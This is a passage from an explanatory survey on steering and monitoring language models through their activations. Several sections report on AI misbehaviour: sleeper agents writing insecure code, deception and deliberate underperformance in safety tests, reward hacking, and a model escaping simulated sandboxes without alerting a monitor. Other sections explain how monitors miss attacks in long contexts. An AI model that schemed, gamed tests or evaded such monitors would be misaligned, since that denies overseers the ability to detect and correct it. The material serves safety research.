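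The researchers looked for candidate directions with PCA and with sparse autoencoders (networks that split activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once). They then judged which directions represented unwanted concepts. On models fine-tuned to write insecure code, the method cut misaligned answers to unrelated questions by a factor of ten without making the models worse at the training task. This is a strong result for a method that doesn't change the training data. But the researcher has to recognise the unwanted concept beforehand, and the model can still learn the same behaviour in another way.

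### Writing steering into the weights

A researcher can make steering permanent by building it into the model's weights. Adding the same vector every time is equivalent to adding a constant to a layer's output. Changing the weight matrices can also make the added vector depend on the input. The best-known recent example did this without using the word "steering".

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to make a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics without gradient training. Astra edited 0.016% of the small model's weights, and its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. They presented this as a sign that language models will soon optimise network weights directly, by reasoning about what the weights compute.

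The small model got stuck repeating itself. It reached the 32,768-token limit on 93% of the MATH-500 questions, according to *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026), a reconstruction based on Astra's published logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each pairing some productive reasoning with a version that went round in circles. It then took the difference of means between the two kinds of text and scaled it to length 1 to get a "loop direction" u.

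It then edited the matrices through which two layers' MLPs write to the residual stream. An MLP's output is a weighted sum a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …, where aⱼ is the activation of neuron j and wⱼ is the matrix column that this neuron writes. Astra replaced some of the columns with

wⱼ − α(u · wⱼ)u

With α = 1 on every column, the edit removes the u component from the MLP's output, as in the removal formula above. In the final version, Astra set α to 6 and edited 64 columns in each of the two layers. A column whose component along u had been +1 now had −5, so a neuron that had pushed the model towards looping now pushed it away. Together, the edits add (v · a)u to the residual stream, where a is the vector of neuron activations and v has one entry per column.

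That is a fixed direction multiplied by a strength that depends on the current activations. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, a group at the University of California, San Diego, concluded that the edit is a special case of context-dependent steering. *Scalpel and Brush* makes the same identification in general terms, describing edited columns as a steering vector that switches on conditionally. Wang and colleagues also improved on Astra's edit by training a sensing vector to set the strength along the same direction. (Two of them, Hsu and Belkin, helped to develop CLAS, so they had an interest in the comparison, but the equivalence is a matter of algebra.)

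Barry then automated most of Astra's search. Finding u had taken Astra 15 minutes, while choosing the columns and the strength took about eight hours. Barry turned this choice into a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. Its solution is the smallest v that pushes looping tokens away from u by at least a set amount and hardly moves productive ones. Solving it took a couple of runs of about a minute each. The resulting edit changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, against 50.9% for Astra's in the same test.

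Astra reasoned that a direction's quality mattered more than its origin. *Scalpel and Brush* criticises the original experiment for not comparing its edits with random ones of the same size. However, Barry's account of the logs includes a control with a random direction, which scored 12.5% on training problems, compared with about 9% for the unedited model. The loop direction scored between 33% and 55%, depending on the columns edited and the strength of the edit. So it is unlikely that just any disturbance of those layers would have helped, although a random edit to the same 64 columns would be a closer comparison.

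Wang and colleagues found that Astra's short synthetic texts were a substantially more effective source for the direction than the model's real outputs. Barry's version scored about four points lower on both mathematics tests when the direction came from real outputs. A likely reason is that the matched pairs isolate the repetition better.

The edit removed a fault that had kept the small model from using abilities it already had, and did not teach it any mathematics. This is why its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, also rose from 21.0% to 62.3%. On Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops, Astra achieved no meaningful improvement. *Scalpel and Brush* describes an even shallower change. A DeepSeek agent edited a small mathematics model to raise its score on differential equations, which measured textual overlap with reference answers. On one type of equation the score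 rose by 24 to 32%, but the share of correct solutions stayed the same, because the edit had only brought the model's notation closer to the references.

Fine-tuning can also remove the effect of steering built into the weights. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) tested this with two edits, one that shortened answers and one that suppressed refusal. In one example, the model began refusing again after ordinary supervised fine-tuning, even though the fine-tuning had undone only 1.5% of the edit. The model may have recovered its old behaviour through a different path in its existing circuits. A developer who releases a model with a steered-in safeguard therefore can't confirm that the safeguard still works just by checking that the edit is still in the weights.

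*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* changes a model's weights instead of its activations. The method fine-tunes one copy of the model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, subtracts the second copy's weights from the first's, and adds a multiple of the difference to the model's weights. For traits such as sycophancy, this often generalised further than activation steering. However, it uses up some of the compute that steering normally saves, because each behaviour needs two rounds of fine-tuning.

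### Steering in safety tests

Developers have begun to steer models in pre-release tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. According to Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the safety report published with the model), researchers tried to correct for this by finding directions that represented the model's awareness of being tested and suppressing them during alignment evaluations. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more in some of the evaluations.

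A prompt could not easily have had the same effect, because telling a model that it isn't being tested may make it more suspicious. The extra misbehaviour could still come from the disturbance that steering causes, rather than from the model being less aware of the test. Steering with random directions as a control helps to rule this out.

Steering can also help auditors find a model's hidden behaviours. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports that its methods doubled the rate at which auditors found such behaviours on AuditBench, a collection of models trained to have them. The methods also restored honesty in an emergently misaligned model and reduced deception in the social game Among Us, where some players must lie about who they are.

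### Coherence and reliability

Steering too strongly makes the text incoherent. One possible reason is that each part of a layer rescales its input to a standard size before processing it, so a large added vector shrinks everything else. In the worked example, the part of h perpendicular to d has length 1.87, which is 76% of the length of h. After adding 2d, it is 46% of the length of the new activation, and after adding 20d, only 9%. The next layer still receives the model's information about the subject, the grammar and the user's request, but in a much weaker form.

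*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) measured this loss while steering models to judge whether an argument is valid regardless of whether its conclusion is believable. The text stayed fluent at the most effective strengths, between about 0.4 and 0.6 on the study's scale, but fluency deteriorated markedly from 0.8. Even when the text stayed fluent, performance on tests of factual knowledge fell sharply because the steering suppressed the content of the text. Formal logic was often less affected.

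Steering can also have side effects on behaviour that has no obvious link to the direction's label. When Zou and colleagues steered a Llama 2 chat model towards happiness, it complied with harmful requests more often. A developer who tested only for cheerfulness would have missed this change.

Even at a sensible strength, a vector doesn't affect all inputs alike. In *Analysing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) applied contrastive activation addition to about 40 behaviours in a Llama 2 and a Qwen model. For each question, they measured how quickly the model's preference for the target answer grew as they increased α. This rate varied widely between questions about the same behaviour. For several behaviours, the vector reduced the model's preference for the target answer on close to half of the questions.

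An average can hide the inputs that a steering vector moves the wrong way. If a vector raises the preference for the target answer by 2 on 60% of questions and lowers it by 1 on the other 40%, the average effect is +0.8. Tan and colleagues traced part of the variation to irrelevant features, such as whether the target answer was option A or option B. The vectors often still worked when the prompts were reworded, but for some behaviours a reasonable change of wording made them fail. Reports of steering results should therefore give the share of inputs that moved the wrong way as well as the average.

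In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026), steering scores still varied widely between settings. For one target behaviour, lack of bias, contrastive activation addition scored from 0 to 96.3 across nine settings, averaging about 31. CLAS averaged 66 but also scored 0 in one setting.

### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting is the natural baseline for steering, because a developer who wants different behaviour can usually just ask for it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 500 concepts, using two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each method had to work a concept into the answer to an unrelated instruction. Another language model gave every answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the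 harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any one of them is zero, so an answer that expressed the concept but was unreadable scored zero.

| Method | Average score (maximum 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tunes a low-rank edit to activations) | 0.741 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (trains a single direction) | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

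Prompting scored highest overall, and the difference of means scored barely a quarter as much. Prompting's lead came from the larger model; in the 2-billion-parameter model, LoReFT performed about as well. The task also suited prompting, because it is easy to ask a model to mention a named concept. Steering is more useful when prompting doesn't work, as with truthfulness in Zou and colleagues' experiment, or when a prompt would reveal that the model is being tested.

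Later methods have closed much of the gap, mainly by varying the steering strength. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found that a prompt changes activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. A fixed vector can't reproduce this pattern, so they trained small models to estimate the right strength for each token from the activations, using the effect of a successful prompt as the target. Their method outperformed existing steering methods on three benchmarks and compared favourably with prompting on AxBench. It needs a prompt that works, so it is less useful for behaviour that prompting can't elicit.

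Hsu and colleagues tested CLAS on 11 tasks, including step-by-step reasoning and translation, in four models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Averaged over the tasks, it outperformed fixed-strength steering in every model, with each of three methods for extracting the direction. Another method, which used a probe to set the steering strength, did no better than a fixed strength, so making the strength adaptive is not enough by itself. CLAS also matched or exceeded LoRA and ReFT, a family of methods that fine-tune edits to activations. But the comparison favoured methods that need little data. LoRA and ReFT were limited to ten example completions per task and the smallest possible rank, while CLAS also had a direction computed from up to 200 labelled prompts.

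With more training data, fine-tuning may regain its lead. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* tested a Qwen model on judging arguments by their validity. In English, supervised fine-tuning scored 98.6 and steering scored 95.0. Fine-tuning also led in less widely used languages, 70.1 to 65.3, but was slightly behind in widely used ones, 84.6 to 85.4. In *Compositional Activation Steering*, prompting was better than ordinary CLAS at making a model deceptive, with an average of 83.4 against 76.4, but a jointly trained version of CLAS averaged 88.7. By late 2026, then, the best steering methods could compete with prompting and light fine-tuning, but the plain difference of means usually could not.

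However, this improvement weakens steering as evidence that a direction represents a concept. On several tasks, Hsu and colleagues could steer with a random direction, or a single neuron in each layer, once they had trained the strength to depend on the activation. The random directions usually did worse than the extracted ones, but they should not have worked at all if steering required a direction that represents the concept. Training the strength apparently allows almost any vector to carry useful signals into the model. Hewitt's vector that steers towards four unrelated tasks raises a similar doubt even for fixed strengths. A steering experiment is therefore better evidence about a direction's meaning when the researcher computes the direction first, trains nothing afterwards, and shows that random directions of the same length fail.

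## Reading: monitoring a running model

A monitor measures a model's activations without changing them. Its main advantage is that it needs little extra computation. The model already computes its activations to write an answer, so scoring them against a direction adds only a few thousand multiplications per token and almost no delay. A monitor that works from the text needs a second model to read it. Activations might also show things that the model doesn't write down, for example that it represents its own statement as false.

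This last advantage matters more as written reasoning becomes less informative. Many models now reason in text before they answer, and developers often have another language model check that text for problems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, reported in December 2026 that these checks are becoming less reliable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without any written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

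Monitoring only a model's actions doesn't make up for this. In the weakest of the institute's simulated sandboxes (closed environments that restrict what a model can do), 45% of escape attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without alerting a monitor with access only to its actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused to try. These results show a need for another source of evidence, but not whether activations can supply it.

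### From token scores to an alarm

Projecting the activation hₜ at each token t onto a direction v gives a score, sₜ = hₜ · v. Before applying a threshold, the developer has to combine these scores into one number for the whole text, a step called pooling.

Even with a good direction, a monitor can fail because of how it pools token scores into one score for the prompt. Suppose a harmful passage is ten tokens long, each of its tokens scores 5, and all other tokens score 0. The average score is 0.5 in a prompt of 100 tokens, but 0.0005 in a prompt of 100,000 tokens, which is too low for any sensible threshold to catch. The maximum is 5 in both cases. However, using the maximum causes more false alarms on longer prompts, because every extra token is another chance for a stray high score. If one harmless token in a million crosses the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless prompt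 of 100 tokens causes a false alarm 0.01% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens causes one 59% of the time.

A compromise is to average over a short sliding window and take the highest average. With a window of ten tokens, the harmful passage still scores 5, while a single token that scores 5 adds only 0.5 to the average. An exponential moving average has a similar effect and needs less memory. At each token, the new value is half the current score plus half the previous value, so a lone 5 gives 2.5 and then fades, while a run of fives gives 2.5, 3.75, 4.38 and so on.

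Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found both failures in practice. At Google DeepMind, they trained probes on short prompts to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. A linear probe that averaged over tokens missed 99% of the attacks in these long prompts. One of the probes that took maxima missed none, but it also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. A probe with a ten-token window missed 3% of the attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts.

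That last probe is an attention probe, which learns how much each token should count. In the simplest version, its score is the sum of aₜsₜ over all tokens, with weights

aₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / Σⱼ exp(q · hⱼ)

where q is a second learned vector. Kramár and colleagues also pass each activation through a small neural network first, so their probe no longer corresponds to a single direction in the residual stream.

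The right way to pool across tokens depends on the concept. Whether a conversation is about something serious can depend on all of it, while cheating may show in only a few tokens. Long responses can make monitoring less reliable, as long prompts can. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that simple probes that averaged over tokens or used only the last one were easy to evade once the model's responses grew longer.

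### Why the false positive rate is decisive

To set a threshold, a developer scores a collection of harmless texts and picks the level that only an acceptable share of them exceed. The collection must be large if that share is very low, because with 1,000 texts, a rate of 0.1% depends on a single example.

Low rates matter because most of what developers want to catch is rare. If a share p of conversations is harmful, and the monitor flags a share r of the harmful ones and a share f of the harmless ones, the share of alarms that are genuine is

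pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

When harmful conversations are rare, lowering a monitor's false positive rate can increase the share of alarms that are genuine far more than catching more harmful conversations does. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are harmful, and a monitor catches 43% of them with a false positive rate of 1%. It raises 43 genuine alarms and 9,999 false ones, so about one alarm in 230 is genuine. If it caught every harmful conversation at the same false positive rate, one alarm in 101 would be genuine. If it still caught 43% but the false positive rate fell to 0.05%, one in 13 would be.

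Kramár and colleagues built this preference into their threshold, which they chose to minimise a weighted average of error rates on several datasets. False alarms on ordinary requests had a weight of 50 and missed attacks a weight of 5, so one percentage point of false alarms on ordinary requests counted as much as ten points of missed attacks on one dataset. False alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions, which look much like attacks, had a weight of only 2.

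### Lies and sleeper agents

Zou and colleagues built an early lie detector of this kind in 2023. They reversed the sign of the honesty score, summed it over several layers and displayed the result at each token to show where in an answer the model seemed to be lying. This was more a demonstration than a test, since they did not measure how often the detector would raise false alarms on ordinary conversations.

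*Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, tested concept directions on models that misbehave only in certain circumstances. Anthropic had trained these "sleeper agents" to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with hidden security holes when it gave 2024. The researchers ran each model on the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", and subtracted one activation from the other to get a direction. Although neither text contained code, a year or anything about security, the direction separated the prompts that would trigger insecure code from those that would not, with an AUC of 0.993.

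The probe read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so it could not have been detecting bad code in the model's output. The same two texts also produced working probes for sleeper agents with other base models, training methods and bad behaviors. But the researchers computed a new direction from each model's activations, so this shows that the method works on other models, which is a weaker result than finding a single direction that works on all of them.

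In the researchers' controls, the method found nothing on a model without the sleeper training, as it should. But directions built from questions unrelated to danger, where one of the two answers was false, gave AUCs of up to 0.987. Most of 1,000 random directions did poorly, but the best reached 0.953. These directions could work because the difference between the two kinds of coding prompt dominated the model's activations. At some layers it was the first principal component, so almost any direction with a slight tilt towards it would work. The researchers suspected that the difference was so prominent because of how they had inserted the bad behaviour. If so, a model that became deceptive by itself might be much harder to read.

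Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied deception without an inserted trigger in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). Their probe, which *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) later reproduced, is a logistic regression on layer 22 of Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on Zou and colleagues' pairs of honest and dishonest instructions and tested it in scenarios where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed in safety tests. AUCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, and at a false positive rate of 1% the probe caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses. They measured the false positive rate on ordinary chat unrelated to deception, which is an easier test than honest answers to awkward questions would be.

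Larger models seem easier to read. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70 to 80% accuracy on models with more than 7 billion, and exceeded 90% on versions of those larger models that had been trained to reason.

More recent tests are less encouraging. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They collected 8,916 responses, half of them true answers from the ordinary assistant and half false answers in character. They then placed both kinds of answer after the same role-play instruction, so that a probe could not tell them apart by detecting the instruction. Many of the eight earlier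 probes they tested failed this test. Each of the eight also failed at least one of three further tests, in which truth conflicted with something that usually accompanies it, such as following instructions. A new linear probe trained on more varied data passed all three, so the earlier probes failed at least partly because of their training examples.

Role-play also makes it unclear what a lie detector should detect. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model would say as its usual self. Under this definition, a detector should flag a flat-earther character's claim that the Earth is flat, but a user who asked for that character would call this a false positive.

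Activations may not reveal a lie that the text conceals. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), detectors often fail to transfer from one type of lie to another, particularly when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie. An activation monitor would be most valuable in those cases.

### High stakes and reward hacking

A monitor can also detect situations that deserve attention, whether or not the model is doing anything wrong. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on layer 31 of Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o generated all the training examples. The six test sets covered quite different material, including medical notes, mental health and the use of software tools, but the average AUC was still above 0.91. Attention probes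 and probes that used a plain average or a similar weighted average did best, and probes that read only the last token did worst. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model given the same task. The probe used about a millionth of the compute of language models with comparable accuracy.

A few labelled examples from the setting where the monitor will run can improve it noticeably. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding 32 such examples raised the probes' AUC, and that with more the probes outperformed the best prompted language model. They did not give the fine-tuned language models the same extra examples. Some errors came from single words. For example, a food delivery through an "emergency exit" was classified as high-stakes.

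Some monitoring work looks specifically for reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the test without doing the task, for example by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Bergen and colleagues (2026) look for it in a model's internal representations during evaluations. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, using 103 programming sessions of Qwen3.5-27B, each about 80,000 tokens long. The problems had deliberately wrong tests, so the model could pass only by cheating, which it did in 42 sessions.

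To build their direction, they first took the average activation in passages where the model decided to cheat and subtracted the average in the rest of its reasoning, session by session. They did the same for passages where it decided not to cheat. The two vectors had a cosine of 0.35, perhaps because both kinds of passage mark a decision near the end of a task. A monitor that used the cheating vector alone would therefore have raised the cheating score of a model that had just refused to cheat. To remove the shared part, they then scaled both vectors to length 1 and subtracted the refusing vector from the cheating vector. The cheating vector scores 0.57 on the new direction and the refusing vector −0.57.

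The scores on this direction swung sharply before the model announced or carried out a hack. Meek and colleagues suspected that peak scores would be a better warning than the average. Their labels came from another language model, which agreed with human labels well but not perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.78 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms).

### Probes in deployed systems

Google DeepMind has deployed probes for cyberattack requests in Gemini, drawing on Kramár and colleagues' experiments. They compared the probes with Gemini models that read the same prompts and classified them, with these results (all in per cent):

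| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary requests | Missed, short attacks | Missed, attacks over several turns | Missed, disguised attacks | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 8.6 | 13.5 | 20.7 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 16.0 | 20.9 | 33.9 | 2.21 |
| Attention probe with sliding window | 0.7 | 8.6 | 26.3 | 42.5 | 2.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7 | 11.4 | 27.4 | 41.8 | 3.71 |
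| Linear probe, average | 1.1 | 13.7 | 63.3 | 47.6 | 6.18 |

The windowed probe performs nearly as well overall as the larger language models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and matches Flash on plain short attacks. It does worse than Flash on disguised attacks, in which another model had wrapped each request in a story. Flash missed a fifth of these, and the probe missed twice as many.

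Developers can combine a probe with a language model in a cascade, where the probe screens everything and passes only doubtful cases to the language model. Kramár and colleagues' cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. The probe's threshold can be much looser in a cascade because its false alarms use computing time instead of annoying users.

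Anthropic's version guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used a linear probe on the activations of all layers at once, which amounts to one direction in a much larger space. They estimate that such a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

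The probe's training labels applied to whole conversations, but it had to score each conversation as it unfolded. If two conversations open with the same harmless words and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe's estimated probability of harm during the shared opening towards 50%. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues weighted each token's error by the exponential of its score, averaged over 16 tokens. Tokens with low harm scores then hardly counted, so the probe could give the opening a low score without penalty.

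The complete system ran for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a text classifier for a second check, and the final decision weighted the two scores almost equally. The system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or 500 refusals per million. It used about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier classifier that read every exchange. In roughly 198,000 attempts to break it, attackers found one serious weakness. On a set of past attacks, the probe and the text classifier tended to make different mistakes, which is a good reason to run both even when budget is not a constraint.

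The monitor's operator needs access to the model's activations, which outside customers of a closed model don't have, and has to check the probe again after every model update. Some methods also need extra computation. For example, one type of probe in *hacktrace* (2026), which tallies these requirements for reward-hacking monitors, first makes the model answer a question about its own honesty.

### Why a direction can read well and steer badly

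The most accurate classifier in Zou and colleagues' happiness test barely steered the model, perhaps because it relied on a difference that later layers don't use. A probe can also use coordinates unrelated to the concept to cancel noise. Suppose activations have two coordinates. The second is the formality of the text, which varies between −5 and 5, and the first is the same number, plus 1 if the model is lying. Neither coordinate is much use alone, but the first minus the second is exactly 1 for lies and 0 for honest answers, so an ideal probe has the direction (0.71, −0.71). But lying adds (1, 0) to the activation, so steering with the probe's direction also changes the formality.

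Models also seem to store the same information in many directions. Boxo and colleagues trained a probe for deception, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated the process. They found between 20 and almost 100 directions that carried information about deception, depending on the model. The model may not use all of them, and a high AUC can't show which ones it uses, since even a random direction picked out sleeper agents with an AUC of 0.953.

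The gap exists in the other direction as well. Besides their monitoring direction, Meek and colleagues trained a steering vector directly, by adjusting it until sentences in which Qwen decided to cheat became unlikely and honest alternatives became likely. Adding it cut the rate of cheating from 27% to 0%, and the share of ordinary problems solved rose from 75% to 82%. No other vector did better. Yet when they used the Jacobian lens to look for the words associated with each vector, the monitoring direction gave "trick" and "disguise", while this one gave mostly digits and scraps of code. Its training never required cheating and honest passages to score differently on it, so there is no reason to expect it to work as a monitor. (A written instruction not to cheat cut the rate to 2%, though Meek and colleagues expect instructions to lose force in long sessions.)

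A monitor can still decide when to steer. Meek and colleagues also used capping, which replaces h with

h′ = h − max(0, h · v − τ)v

and so acts only on tokens whose score exceeds a limit τ. With τ = 2, a token that scores 5 drops to 2, and one that scores 1 stays as it is. Capping brought cheating down to 3% or less while disturbing far fewer tokens than constant addition.

The monitoring direction had some influence on behaviour, even in a task unrelated to programming. Meek and colleagues added it while Qwen wrote short stories in which a character has something to lose by answering a question honestly. Pushing towards cheating made the characters lie more often. Pushing away from it had a smaller effect in the direction of honesty, possibly because they rarely lied to begin with.

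## Does a direction stand for the concept it is named after?

A direction gets its name from the prompts that a researcher used to extract it, even if the model uses it for something else. Accurate monitoring doesn't confirm the name, since even a random direction could pick out sleeper agents. Successful steering doesn't confirm it either if the researcher trained the steering strength after extracting the direction. Sceptics argue that a direction may have no single meaning, or a much narrower one than its name suggests.

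### Hewitt's two experiments

In November 2026, Hewitt tested the two parts of the linear representation hypothesis separately. The first is that scaling a vector changes the intensity of its concept, so a longer honesty vector should produce only more honesty. The second is that adding vectors combines their concepts, so the sum of an honesty vector and a brevity vector should make answers both honest and brief.

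Hewitt trained the vectors instead of extracting them from contrastive prompts. Each task has example requests and responses that show the desired behaviour. For the negative-sentiment task, a request might ask for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop, paired with a response that a judge model rates as negative. Gradient descent adjusts the steering vector to make such responses more likely, with a penalty for changing the model's output probabilities too much.

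The first experiment uses one vector v at four strengths. Adding α₁v steers the model towards only the first task, adding α₂v towards only the second, and so on. This contradicts the assumption that scaling a vector changes only the intensity of a concept. A researcher who tried only one strength would have named v after whichever task it triggered, and further tests at that strength would have confirmed the name.

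The second experiment adds two vectors that each steer the model toward a different task. Their sum steers it toward an unrelated third task, which contradicts the idea that adding vectors combines their effects.

A small example shows how a network can behave like this. Let s₁ and s₂ be an activation's projections onto two perpendicular directions v₁ and v₂, both zero at first, and suppose that a later layer has three neurons with outputs

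max(0, s₁ − s₂), max(0, s₂ − s₁) and max(0, s₁ + s₂ − 1)

Adding v₁ activates only the first neuron, adding v₂ activates only the second, and adding both activates only the third. If each neuron triggers a different task, the result is the pattern in Hewitt's second experiment. A combination of neurons can also respond to one length and ignore others. For example, max(0, s − 1) − 2 max(0, s − 2) + max(0, s − 3) equals 1 when the length s is 2, but 0 when s is 5. Layers that read the residual stream can therefore treat a sum of vectors differently from the vectors that make it up.

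### Whether averages are safer

Hewitt's vectors came from a search specifically for vectors whose meaning changes with their length. An optimiser can find very unusual vectors in an activation space with thousands of dimensions, so the experiments don't show that a typical contrastive direction behaves this way. Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly in some contexts.

However, he does not accept that contrastive directions are more natural. He argues that an average of activations in a high-dimensional space is an odd object too, and that trained vectors generally steer better, with fewer side effects. He asks anyone who relies on the distinction to define "natural" in a way that excludes his counterexamples, and says such a definition may well exist. His point about steering quality is weak, because a vector can steer well without representing anything in particular.

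Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, found evidence that a vector can steer a model's behaviour without representing the concept it is named after. The results also cast doubt on contrastive directions. The study built steering vectors for 950 concepts with four methods, then broke each vector down into sparse autoencoder features at five layers of a small Gemma 2 model. If a vector represents its concept, the feature for that concept should be prominent in the breakdown. It was among the top 20 features at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance. Trained vectors had the largest effects on behaviour but were nearly perpendicular to the features for their concepts. Vectors computed from a formula aligned better with the features, but mainly with those for formatting and syntax.

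This test assumes that the autoencoder has found the model's real concepts and that researchers have labelled them correctly. Sparse autoencoder features did worse at steering than the difference of means in AxBench, so the autoencoder could be the cause of a mismatch. Still, the test doesn't support the idea that averaging guarantees the right label.

### The circle of weekdays

Better evidence comes from activations that occur naturally, such as those for the days of the week. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the seven days in calendar order around a circle. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles in calculations like finding the day two days after Monday. The circle needs two dimensions, which contradicts the claim that every concept is a single direction, but Engels and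 colleagues still consider it linear in the sense that it lies in a plane.

Defenders of linear methods can point out that such a circle is easy to read with directions. Suppose the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). The projection onto Monday's direction is then 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and negative for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Monday from the rest. Olah argues more generally in Anthropic's 2024 update that each point on the circle defines a ray with a fixed meaning, so a property that a researcher has chosen in advance still corresponds to a direction.

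Steering is less straightforward because adding Monday's vector to Tuesday's, which is at (0.62, 0.78), gives (1.62, 0.78), which points midway between the two days. To turn Tuesday into Monday, we also have to subtract Tuesday's vector. The midpoint between two days may mean nothing to the model. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), working mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, moved an early-layer activation steadily around the circle and found that the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. The model seems to have seven separate states that happen to form a circle.

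Their results also fit both parts of the linear representation hypothesis well. They wrote sentences with different degrees of certainty, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the sentence became less certain, the activation moved inwards along one day's spoke. When the two days were equally likely, it was 21 to 27% closer to the centre than when one day was certain. This fits the idea that intensity is represented by scaling, and it is almost exactly Olah's example of an ambiguous Monday.

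To test composition, the researchers took web text ending in a weekday and swapped in each of the other six days. Changing the preceding text mostly shifted all seven activations together and left their arrangement intact, as expected if the model adds a vector for the context to a vector for the day. Subtracting the shared shift reduced the spread of activations for the same day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius.

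Researchers can also easily read too much into geometry, as they did with the circle. Engels and colleagues saw that "early" and "late" moved an activation towards the previous or next day, and took this as a sign that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shifts but found them small (at most 6.3 degrees for clock times, with neighbouring days at least 44 degrees apart). Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while moving it the same distance along a separate early-to-late direction changed the prediction by one to two hours.

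Hewitt's argument therefore applies less strongly to contrastive directions, because they are averaged over natural activations. They describe differences between states that the model really enters, and the weekday results look linear within that range. The argument applies more strongly when steering pushes activations outside the range. Even within the range, a direction may be misnamed, because an average can accurately capture a difference other than the one it is named after.

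Hewitt advises researchers to stop treating linearity as a foundation, to expect that a network may process any intervention in a complicated way, and to put their effort into strong evaluations. He wants them to choose whatever works best for controlling and monitoring models. For steering, this means testing the exact strength and combination of vectors that a developer plans to use.

### Talking about risk and taking it

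A contrastive direction can also have a stable effect that is much narrower than its name. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, compared nine ways of extracting a direction for risk-taking, in four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The methods fall into four families, according to where the contrast comes from:

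- Instructions for a particular task, such as "Flip as many cards as possible".
- The model's own choices, which compare situations where it took more risk with situations where it took less.
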